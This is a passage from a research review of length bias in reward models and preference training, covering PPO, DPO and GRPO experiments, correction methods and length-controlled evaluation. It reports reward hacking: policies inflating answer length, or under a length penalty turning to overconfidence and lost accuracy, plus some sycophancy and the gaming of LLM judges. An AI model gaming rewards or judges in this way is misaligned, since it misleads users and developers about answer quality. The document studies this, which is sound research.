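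DeBERTa also fits the earlier explanation that reward models rely on length when they learn little else. On RewardBench 2, it picked the best answer only 26.4% of the time, compared with 89.4% for Skywork-Llama-8B. The newer models were more accurate in general but still made errors in the other direction.

### Benchmark results from 2026

Recent benchmarks test length together with other surface features, such as formatting and a confident tone. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated five reward models on two such benchmarks before trying to correct the models. RM-Bench-Hard is designed to expose reliance on surface features. Arena-StyleConflict is the team's own selection of Arena votes in which style and the voters' preference conflict. Random guessing would score 50% on either.

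| Reward model, uncorrected | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 22.9% |
| GRM-3B | 48.9% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 20.3% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% | 50.7% |
| GRM-8B | 50.9% | 34.1% |

The average on RM-Bench-Hard is 52.5%, hardly better than guessing. Four of the five models ranked most of the Arena pairs differently from the voters. The Skywork model matched the voters' choice on fewer than a quarter of the pairs, even though it belongs to the same series as three of the models that penalised verbose mathematics.

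Part of that result comes from the design of the test. Arena voters prefer longer answers on average, but a test of conflicts between style and preference consists mostly of cases where they went against that average. A reward model that had learned the voters' average taste perfectly could therefore score below 50%. The low scores show that these models rely on style where it misleads them. They don't show that the models weight style more heavily than people do, or how much of the effect comes from length.

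JudgeBiasBench, from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), covers 12 types of bias and measures them only on pairs that the judge originally ranked correctly. Without this rule, a benchmark can count plain inability as bias. This matters for a model like DeBERTa, which got half of the ordinary mathematics pairs wrong.

A preference for longer responses is no longer a general property of reward models. Four recent models gave correct solutions lower scores for being long, and the same model can look biased or neutral depending on the answers it compares. Some recent work still says that reward models favour longer responses, including *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which cites Singhal and colleagues but doesn't include reward models in its own experiments. The claim fairly describes the models that Singhal and colleagues trained in 2023 and the ten that Hu and colleagues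 scored a year later.

All of these tests used public reward models, mostly with eight billion parameters or fewer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the reward models behind their current assistants. Those reward models may be larger, use different data or combine several scores. An outsider who sees a commercial assistant write too much therefore can't tell whether its reward model raises scores for length, lowers them or does neither.

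## How training on the reward lengthens answers

Even a faint reward for length can make answers much longer once developers train a policy against it.

### From a small reward to a long answer

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose the lengths of the starting model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 60. The reward rises by 0.002 points per token, and β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.05. An answer 100 tokens longer than another then scores 0.2 points more. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller would prefer the longer answer 55% of the time, which is about how often the longer answer wins in WebGPT.

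Reinforcement learning compounds this small advantage over many steps. The policy writes a batch of answers of varying length. The longer ones score slightly above average, so the algorithm makes their tokens more likely, including those that continue the answer where a shorter one would have stopped. The next batch is a little longer on average, its longest answers are longer than any before, and the process repeats.

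The penalty eventually stops the growth. If the whole bell curve moves up by d tokens, the average reward rises by 0.002 × d, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence is d² / (2 × 60²). The first ten tokens therefore earn 0.02 points and cost only 0.0007. But the cost grows with the square of the shift, and growth stops paying when one more token costs as much as it earns:

0.002 = 0.05 × d / 60²

d = slope × variance / β = 0.002 × 3,600 / 0.05 = 144 tokens

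The exact solution for the optimal policy gives the same result. Multiplying the starting bell curve by exp(0.002 × length / 0.05) produces another bell curve, with the same standard deviation and a mean of 344 tokens. Fewer than 1% of the starting model's answers were that long. Yet according to the formula, a labeller comparing a typical new answer with a typical old one would have only a 57% chance of preferring the new one.

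The shift also depends on how much the starting model's answers vary in length, because training changes the probabilities of answers the model could already write. If the standard deviation were 30 tokens instead of 60, the mean would rise by 36 tokens instead of 144. With the standard deviation still at 60, halving β would double the shift to 288 tokens.

The lengths of real answers don't follow a bell curve exactly. Many datasets have a long tail of very long answers, which training can favor, and this would make the shift larger. A real reward may also level off beyond some length, which would make the shift smaller.

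### Answer length before and after PPO

Singhal and colleagues measured how much answers lengthened during training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. For each of the three reward models described above, they trained one policy for 150 to 200 steps and compared its answers with those of the starting model.

| Training data | Mean tokens before | Mean tokens after | Reward gain | Gain at similar length | Share remaining |
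|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

Answers grew in all three cases and more than doubled on WebGPT. The Stack Exchange figure is probably too low, because Singhal and colleagues capped answers at 256 tokens. The average reached that cap, so nearly every answer must have been cut off.

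The last two columns come from comparing answers of similar length. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from the starting and trained models into bands 20 tokens wide, such as 100 to 119 tokens. In each band, they calculated how much higher the trained model's answers scored, then averaged these gains, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The average shows how much the reward rose apart from changes in length. On WebGPT, almost none of the reward gain remained, so training had raised the score almost entirely by making answers longer.

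The 2% figure is uncertain because the trained model's WebGPT answers were so much longer that few length bands contained answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a drift penalty three times as heavy, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The share of the gain not explained by length was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack Exchange and 19.1% on RLCD, so length still accounted for most of the gain on two of the three datasets. The cap on answer length may partly explain why Stack Exchange differed, since answers there started close to the limit and could not get much longer to increase their reward.

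The band comparison also counts useful additions as effects of length. One WebGPT prompt asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. The starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then went through the other options in a long paragraph. Another prompt asked why adults don't roll out of bed. The starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory, and the trained model added discomfort, safety and medical conditions before concluding that it was mostly "a matter of choice and comfort". Both answers moved to a longer band, but only the first clearly improved.

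Whether PPO lengthens answers depends on the reward. Answers grew longer in Singhal and colleagues' other runs, but not when they trained a policy against their harmlessness reward model, which tended to give shorter answers higher scores.

### A reward for length alone

If the learned rewards mostly paid for length, a reward that measured nothing else should do about as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with a formula:

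reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer is the target length, and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. The reward depends only on length, so a correct answer and a false one of the same length earn the same reward.

Singhal and colleagues compared the results using AlpacaFarm, in which 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models choose between two answers. The table gives each method's average answer length and how often its answers beat the starting model's on 500 prompts.

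| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no drift penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight starting answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

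The length-only reward did as well as the learned one on all three datasets, since gaps of one or two points are within the range of chance with 500 prompts. By this measure, reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons improved the policy little more than rewarding length alone did.

A preference for longer answers among the simulated annotators, a possibility Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, can't fully explain these win rates. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. RLCD shows the same pattern. On WebGPT, the learned reward also produced answers almost twice as long as the length-only reward did, but their win rates differed by two percentage points.

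So training for length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty ruled out easy ways of filling space, such as repetition, because the starting model would rarely write such text, and that the policy therefore had to reach the target with more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD became longer but won less often, which fits this explanation. Another possibility is that the target mainly removed fragments and other very short answers, which would improve the win rate without adding many tokens to the average.

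These experiments used policies with seven billion parameters and the fairly inaccurate reward models described earlier. The results are strong evidence about open training recipes in 2023, but they don't show that length accounts for most of what preference training does in current assistants. The experiments also had no human judges, so they can't show whether people would have found the length-only policy as helpful as the other one.

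### Growth without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation also lengthens answers, although it has no reward model to exploit. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human choices, Anthropic's HH data and a set of short summaries of Reddit posts.

The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the Anthropic data (5% longer) and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries (8% longer). The trained models' answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the data. As the bell-curve example shows, this can happen because the preference data determine how much reward a longer answer gets, but nothing in the formula keeps the policy's answers close to the lengths in the data.

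The formula also predicts more growth when β is lower, and Park and colleagues found this when they compared values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. With β at 0.1 on the Anthropic data, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the training data. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Further training mostly added length and drift, whereas a run with an explicit length penalty kept improving. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO learns length first and then fails to pick up subtler features, much as the reward models in the previous section did.

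When Singhal and colleagues ran DPO on their three datasets, answers also grew longer, though less than with PPO. Average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

To find the source of the growth, Park and colleagues examined the reward that a DPO policy implies:

implicit reward = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

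On answers from the preference data, this reward had little or no correlation with length. On the policy's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward (a correlation of roughly 0.55 to 0.68). Park and colleagues conclude that the bias appears when the model moves beyond its training data, as Shen and colleagues had found for separate reward models.

However, some of that correlation may arise even if training never favoured length. An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. In text that the policy wrote, the average token is more likely under the policy than under the starting model, so longer answers tend to get a higher implicit reward. The doubling of answer length is better evidence because it doesn't depend on this calculation.

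The same sum may affect training directly, because a longer answer gives DPO more token probabilities to adjust. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation process is sensitive to length, and reports that a modified version produced answers 10% to 40% shorter. If that is right, DPO could make an assistant wordier even when the preference data doesn't favour longer answers.

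### When the update rule favours length

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems often uses a checker instead of a reward model. An answer gets a reward of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 if it isn't, so the reward doesn't depend on length. Answers can still get longer because of how the algorithm turns the reward into an update.

The best-known case is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model released in 2025. The policy writes several answers to the same question. Each answer gets an advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

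advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

weight on each token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer

The division by length in the second line causes the problem. Suppose the policy writes four answers, two correct and two incorrect. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each incorrect answer has an advantage of −1. If the incorrect answers are 100 and 1,000 tokens long, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as strongly. When the answers are correct, the shorter one gets more encouragement per token.

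Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this effect and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). It removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each version on competition mathematics problems, using the 0-or-1 reward and no drift penalty.

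While the reward was rising, outputs grew longer under both versions, probably because working through more steps helped the model solve problems. Dividing by length therefore can't explain all the growth. Once improvement slowed, outputs kept getting longer under ordinary GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter incorrect answers and was about as accurate.

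*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that the division would favour shorter outputs if a model trained only on correct answers and longer outputs if it trained only on incorrect ones. The formula alone doesn't show which effect is larger when a model trains on both. In the experiments of *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers, which suggests that the weak penalty on long mistakes adds a good deal of length.

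Later work has found the same pattern in newer models. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that under GRPO, incorrect answers from a small Qwen3 model tended to be longer than correct ones. Harder questions could explain some of the difference, since they take more work and lead to more mistakes. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to the way GRPO averages and normalises, not to checkable rewards themselves, and notes that Dr. GRPO's correction makes training updates noisier. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends the correction to developers whose models' outputs keep getting longer while accuracy stays flat.

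PPO implementations can have the same problem as GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source ones and found that all of them divided by answer length, although the PPO formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers copied the practice from pretraining, where every text block has the same length and the division is harmless. One of the five is TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, so the division may have contributed to some of the growth in their experiments. The harmlessness run by Singhal and colleagues suggests that the division wasn't enough to lengthen answers unless the reward also encouraged length.

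These mathematics experiments measured the length of the whole output, which is mostly reasoning. They are therefore better evidence about how much a model reasons about a problem than about the length of its final answer.

### Output length across released models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported in 2025 that responses to benchmark questions were getting longer. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), citing Epoch's figures, reports that average output grew about 2.2-fold a year for models without a separate reasoning stage and about fivefold a year for reasoning models. Reasoning models wrote about eight times as many tokens as the others.

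Epoch AI doesn't seem to have updated the series recently, as the ten latest entries in its *Data Insights*, from September to November 2026, don't include a new version. A more recent comparison, reported second-hand in gu-log's blog post *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), shows token use falling instead. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems in April 2025, and in December GPT-5.2 got the same score with five million. The older model was on a high reasoning setting and the newer one on a low setting, so the comparison shows that the same score took fewer tokens, not that outputs became shorter in general.

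The growth in Epoch's series is not in itself evidence of length bias. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* explains that providers generally count a model's reasoning and its final answer together when they charge for output. A token count could therefore rise fivefold while the visible answer stayed the same length.

Longer outputs can also be worth the extra computation. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites an analysis that linked about half of the progress by leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to using more computation when the model answers. Developers intend some of this length. OpenAI lets customers set how much a model reasons, and moving from medium to high increases output by about 60% without retraining.

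The figures for models without a reasoning stage are closer to what users read, but they have the same basic weakness. Epoch's averages don't distinguish useful additions, such as the working on a mathematics problem, from padding, such as unwanted facts about Jupiter, because they have no baseline like the shortest sufficient answers that Borisov and colleagues use. Even with such a baseline, a trend across released models couldn't show how much of the excess came from the example answers used in fine-tuning, the reward or the update rule.

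## Attempts to remove length from the reward

Researchers have tried to stop this growth by changing the comparisons, the reward model or the formula that trains the policy. Most of these methods shorten answers, but showing that the shorter answers are as good is harder. A correction can also push training towards another shortcut.

### Balancing the comparisons

Singhal and colleagues' one clear success came from using PPO to train policies against the reward models fitted to the length-balanced data described earlier. On Stack Exchange, the resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 under standard PPO and 203 for the starting model. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators preferred its answers to those of standard PPO 57% of the time.

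Those annotators are language models that may themselves be biased towards long answers, so a win for answers that were 42% shorter is more convincing. But most of the standard PPO answers had hit the 256-token cap, and an answer that stops mid-sentence is easier to beat.

The same method worked less well elsewhere. The table gives the average length and win rate against standard PPO for each change Singhal and colleagues made to the reward model's data.

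| Reward model's data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (standard PPO) | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
| Balanced by length | no result | 148 tokens, 57% | 82 tokens, 44% |
| Answers to other questions added | 139 tokens, 49% | 256 tokens, 58% | 112 tokens, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141 tokens, 44% | 244 tokens, 44% | 97 tokens, 50% |

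Singhal and colleagues suggest that balancing worked on Stack Exchange because its data contain other features that are easy to learn. On WebGPT, adding mismatched answers was the most successful change, since the policy's answers became 40% shorter and won about as often as before.

### Giving length a score of its own

Another approach keeps all the comparisons and trains a separate score to account for length. Shen and colleagues trained a main network, meant to learn what people value, alongside a bias-only network meant to pick up length. They combined the two as a product of experts, which multiplies the networks' probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this amounts to adding their scores:

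score while fitting the labels = main score + length score

score during reinforcement learning = main score

If the longer answer wins and the length score already predicts it, the loss is small and the main network learns little from that pair. If the shorter answer wins, the length score predicts the wrong result, so the main network has to learn to predict the label from something other than length.

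*ODIN* (2024) uses one reward model with two output layers, or heads. Both heads train on ordinary preference data, with a loss designed to send the length signal to one head and the quality signal to the other. Developers discard the length head before reinforcement learning.

Either design can also discard some of the credit for useful content, such as worked examples, that makes answers longer.

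### Subtracting points for length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed number of points for every token:

corrected reward = reward − α × length

The invented bell-curve example from the previous section shows how sensitive the average length is to α. There, the reward rose by 0.002 points per token, and training lengthened the average answer from 200 tokens to 344. Setting α to 0.002 would keep the average at 200, while 0.003 would reduce it to 128. If half of the original 0.002 reflected useful content, the right value would be 0.001, but no one could tell that from the scores alone.

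Singhal and colleagues tied the penalty to the spread of the rewards:

corrected reward = reward + (1 − length / N) × σ

Here N is a maximum length and σ is a running average of the rewards' standard deviation within a batch. An answer half as long as N gains half a standard deviation, and an answer of length N gains nothing. On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, training with this penalty did not raise the reward. On RLCD, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72 but won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO.

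"A Long Way to Go" also tested a heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model, replacing very long answers in each batch with other answers, and rescaling the reward. On WebGPT, each change cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. Rescaling reduced quality the least, with a 49% win rate against standard training. But in every run that trained successfully, answers were still longer than the starting model's.

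A fixed penalty assumes that each extra token adds the same number of points. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, let the effect vary with length. For each answer, their method takes the part of the dataset closest to it in length and fits a straight line through the rewards, giving the nearest answers the most weight. The height of the line at that length is the estimated effect of length:

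corrected reward = reward − estimated reward for an answer of that length

Locally weighted regression needs no retraining. It works if the effect of length changes gradually enough that a straight line fits well over a short range. But it subtracts the whole average relation between length and reward, including any part that exists because longer answers have better content.

Zhao and colleagues fit the curve with a small neural network and then retrain the reward model. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts from a reward model trained in the usual way. The small network receives only the length of each answer and learns to predict the reward from it. The reward model then trains on a combined loss:

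loss = |correlation between the reward and the reward predicted from length| + Bradley-Terry loss

The first term penalises any relation with length, linear or nonlinear, and the second keeps the reward model consistent with the labels. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps.

The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places fell slightly. A constant penalty per token would therefore be too small for short answers or too large for long ones.

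Zhao and colleagues used each corrected reward model to label 8,000 pairs for DPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, answers averaged 254 tokens with the uncorrected reward model, 244 with ODIN, 227 with a fixed penalty and 174 with FiMi-RM. FiMi-RM also had the highest win rate against the starting model, 67% as judged by GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues chose the settings for the rival methods as well as for their own, FiMi-RM, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

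### Removing length from the activations

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's activations, which form a long vector, h. Using the school mathematics problems described earlier, they averaged the vectors for verbose correct solutions, did the same for concise correct solutions, and took the difference. Scaled to a length of one, this difference is a direction, p, that separates verbose from concise solutions. They then remove the part of each activation that lies along it:

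corrected activation = h − (p · h) p

The method removes the signal for verbosity entirely, and the final layer computes the score from what remains. It can therefore correct a reward model that penalises long answers as well as one that favours them. In the mathematics test, it narrowed the gap in both cases without lowering accuracy on concise solutions.

The correction also carried over to RewardBench 2, where the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across the five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues do not consider this a meaningful loss because it is within a margin of five percentage points, although they note that only about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

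They then had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to a prompt (best-of-N selection). When they recomputed the direction from AlpacaEval prompts, the correction improved the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often answers would win at equal length, for four of the five models. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Choosing among existing answers optimizes the reward less strongly than training a policy does.

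### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park and colleagues put the penalty into the objective from which they derive the training formula. If the policy maximises reward minus α × length, minus the usual drift penalty, then the reward implied by the best policy becomes

reward = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model) + α × length + a constant for the prompt

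Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the constant and leaves ordinary DPO with one extra term, α × (length of the preferred answer − length of the rejected answer).

Suppose α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives the preferred answer a 50% chance of winning. The extra term raises that to 62%, so the label is less surprising and the update is about a quarter weaker. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the chance falls to 38% and the update is about a quarter stronger.

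*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* changes how DPO calculates an answer's likelihood, to separate a preference for verbosity from the other information in each preference pair. This addresses the possibility, raised earlier, that DPO lengthens answers even when the labels don't favour length.

### When the correction goes too far

Overcorrection is easiest to see when a test separates cases where the longer answer is better from cases where it is worse. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used RM-Bench this way to test a fixed length penalty and the calibration method of Huang and colleagues on two reward models, FsfairX and GRM. The more elaborately styled answer is better in RM-Bench's easy split, while the plainer answer is better in its hard split.

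| Reward model | Correction | Styled answer is better | Plain answer is better | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Calibration | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

Calibration reversed FsfairX's bias, from being much more accurate when the correct answer was the styled one to being much more accurate when it was the plain one. Overall accuracy didn't change, so a developer who looked only at that figure would miss the bias both before and after calibration. Calibration made GRM almost equally accurate in both cases, which suggests that the same method can suit one reward model and overcorrect another.

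The length penalty looks mild in this table but had a large effect on training data. When GRM labelled pairs for DPO, it preferred the longer answer 55% of the time without a correction and 26% of the time with the penalty. A Llama model trained on the penalised labels wrote answers 20% shorter than it had before DPO. Its plain win rate was 40%, compared with 47% for the model trained on uncorrected labels. Its length-controlled win rate was 44%, compared with 38%. Whether the penalty helped depends on which win rate better reflects what users want.

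Shinoda and colleagues propose a gentler method that finds neurons that track length or one of four other surface features and replaces their activations with median values. It edits fewer than 2% of neurons. Accuracy barely changed on the easy split, but on the hard split it changed by only two points for GRM and fell slightly for FsfairX. The trained models' answers also stayed about as long, so the method seems to avoid overcorrection largely because its effect is small.

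FiMi-RM also loses accuracy where the longer answer is preferred. With Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy on those pairs fell from 80.7% to 73.6%, while its accuracy on the other pairs rose from 56.9% to 65.7%. Zhao and colleagues argue that the loss shows the reward model no longer uses length as a shortcut, since a model that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on the first group whatever the answers said. This is a fair argument, but the same loss would appear if the model had stopped rewarding useful detail.

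In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), which Fein and colleagues cite, Bu, Huo and colleagues had already observed that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and give poor results. Zhao and colleagues describe the paper's remedy as a prompt analyser that reweights the reward for each prompt. Unlike a single correction fitted to the average, this can treat a question that needs a long explanation differently from one that needs only a name.

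### When training finds another proxy

Removing length from the reward can also lead the policy to exploit another surface feature, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to be correlated with one another, and each is a weak indicator of quality. If a developer stops rewarding one of them, training can still raise the reward through the others.

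To demonstrate this, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO. The reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the mathematics test, minus a length penalty:

corrected reward = reward − λ × tokens / 100

They repeated the training four times with the penalty λ at each of 0, 4 and 8. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the averages changed as follows.

| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
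|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | no change | no change |

The third row is the chance that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence is no guide to correctness. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, so the penalty caused the decline. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the training a complete success.

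Hedging plausibly links length to confidence. A phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about ten tokens, which lowers the reward by 0.8 points at the highest penalty. Reward models already tend to give such phrases lower scores. Fein and colleagues found that their reward models were 22.6% less accurate on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Dropping the hedge therefore reduces the length penalty and also tends to raise the score before the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues suspected the reverse effect in InstructGPT, where rewarding admissions of uncertainty may have made answers longer.

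However, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 0.15 while stated confidence rose by only 0.04. Some of the lost accuracy could simply come from cutting text that helped the model reach the right answer, which would be overcorrection alongside substitution.

The penalty was also strong. At the highest setting, an answer gains 2.7 points for being 34 tokens shorter, which corresponds to a 94% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model had little length bias to begin with, since its scores were only weakly related to length within a prompt. The experiment is therefore good evidence that heavy pressure on length can damage a model, but weaker evidence about removing a strong length bias from a reward model. It also covers only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

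Shinoda and colleagues saw a milder side effect in other models. After DPO with labels from GRM, a Gemma model used an average of 0.50 exclamation marks per answer. The average rose to 0.66 with the length penalty and to 0.62 with calibration. Labels from FsfairX produced no such rise.

A penalty on length could also favour flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt. However, they found no significant change in flattery in their GRPO experiment.

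### Why tests on stored answers can't certify a fix

Researchers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, checking that the corrected reward no longer correlates with length and still ranks better answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues argue that no test of this kind can guarantee that a correction has worked.

Many corrections estimate the effect of length on a set of stored answers, then subtract it, so a test on the same answers will find no length effect. As with the accuracy tests described earlier, the correction can fail when the policy writes answers unlike the stored ones. For example, the policy may write many short, confident errors when the stored set contains few.

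Their proof compares four cases with the same reward model, the same correction and the same stored answers. Only the starting model differs. Any score calculated from the stored answers is identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, yet the trained policies turn out differently. In the first case, quality improves without side effects. In the second, quality improves but a different bias grows. In the third, a different bias grows and quality doesn't improve. In the fourth, quality falls because the correction went too far. The proof shows, in a simplified mathematical setting, that tests on stored answers can mislead, but it doesn't show how often they do.

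A retest of the calibration method suggests that the problem is practical. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled answers to all AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models then favoured shorter ones, three of them more strongly than they had originally favoured either shorter or longer answers. When the calibrated models picked the best of several answers, the length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of one model's choices dropped by 3.6 percentage points.

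Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and found none that reported enough evidence to certify success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. These include work by Singhal, Park, Bu and Huang and their colleagues, and the activation method, which Lamparth and Fein had developed. Another twelve measured an improvement in the answers that a policy wrote or a reward model selected, but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't measure that improvement. Many of the methods may work despite the missing evidence.

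Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train a policy or select answers, with at least two starting models. Researchers should then report changes in correctness, length, stated confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Even this can rule out substitution only among the features they measure.

BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues published in 2026, comes closer to that standard. It edits the weights of the reward model's final layer to reduce their dependence on features such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and it chooses which features to correct for each dataset. Liu and colleagues then trained two policies with GRPO, one using the original version of a Mistral-7B reward model and the other using the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers for quality on a scale of 1 to 10.

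| Policy | Before training | Original reward | Edited reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 274 words, quality 4.24 | 331 words, quality 4.29 | 285 words, quality 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 301 words, quality 3.85 | 318 words, quality 4.02 | 291 words, quality 4.01 |

The edited reward also made both policies less sycophantic. The second policy is the same small model that became less accurate under the length penalty of Lamparth and colleagues. With the edited reward, its answers were 8% shorter than with the original reward, compared with 17% in the penalty experiment, and their rated quality did not drop. But the ratings are general quality scores that don't separately measure stated confidence or accuracy on factual questions, so they could miss a rise in confident errors.

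## Evaluations that control for length

Developers often test an assistant by having an LLM judge compare its answers with another model's. If the judge favours longer answers, a wordy assistant can rank above a better one, and developers may keep the training that made it wordy.

AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo acts as the judge. For each instruction, it compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval's designers didn't control for length at first, because people showed biases similar to the judge's in the data they had analysed. But once AlpacaEval was used as a leaderboard, it became clear that models could exploit the judge's bias in ways that probably wouldn't have worked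 on people.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Yann Dubois and colleagues measured how much the win rate depended on length. They compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own ordinary answers, so its win rate without special instructions was 50%. The win rate fell to 22.9% when they told the model to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

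### How the length-controlled win rate works

To calculate the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(length gap / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ]

The logistic function, 1 / [1 + exp(−x)], also turns score gaps into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula. The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the general difference in strength between the tested model and the baseline. In the second term, the length gap is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that gap across instructions, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices for this model. The third term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, γ.

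The tanh function gives each additional increase in length less weight than the one before. It equals 0.76 when the length gap is one standard deviation and 0.96 when it is two, and it never exceeds 1.

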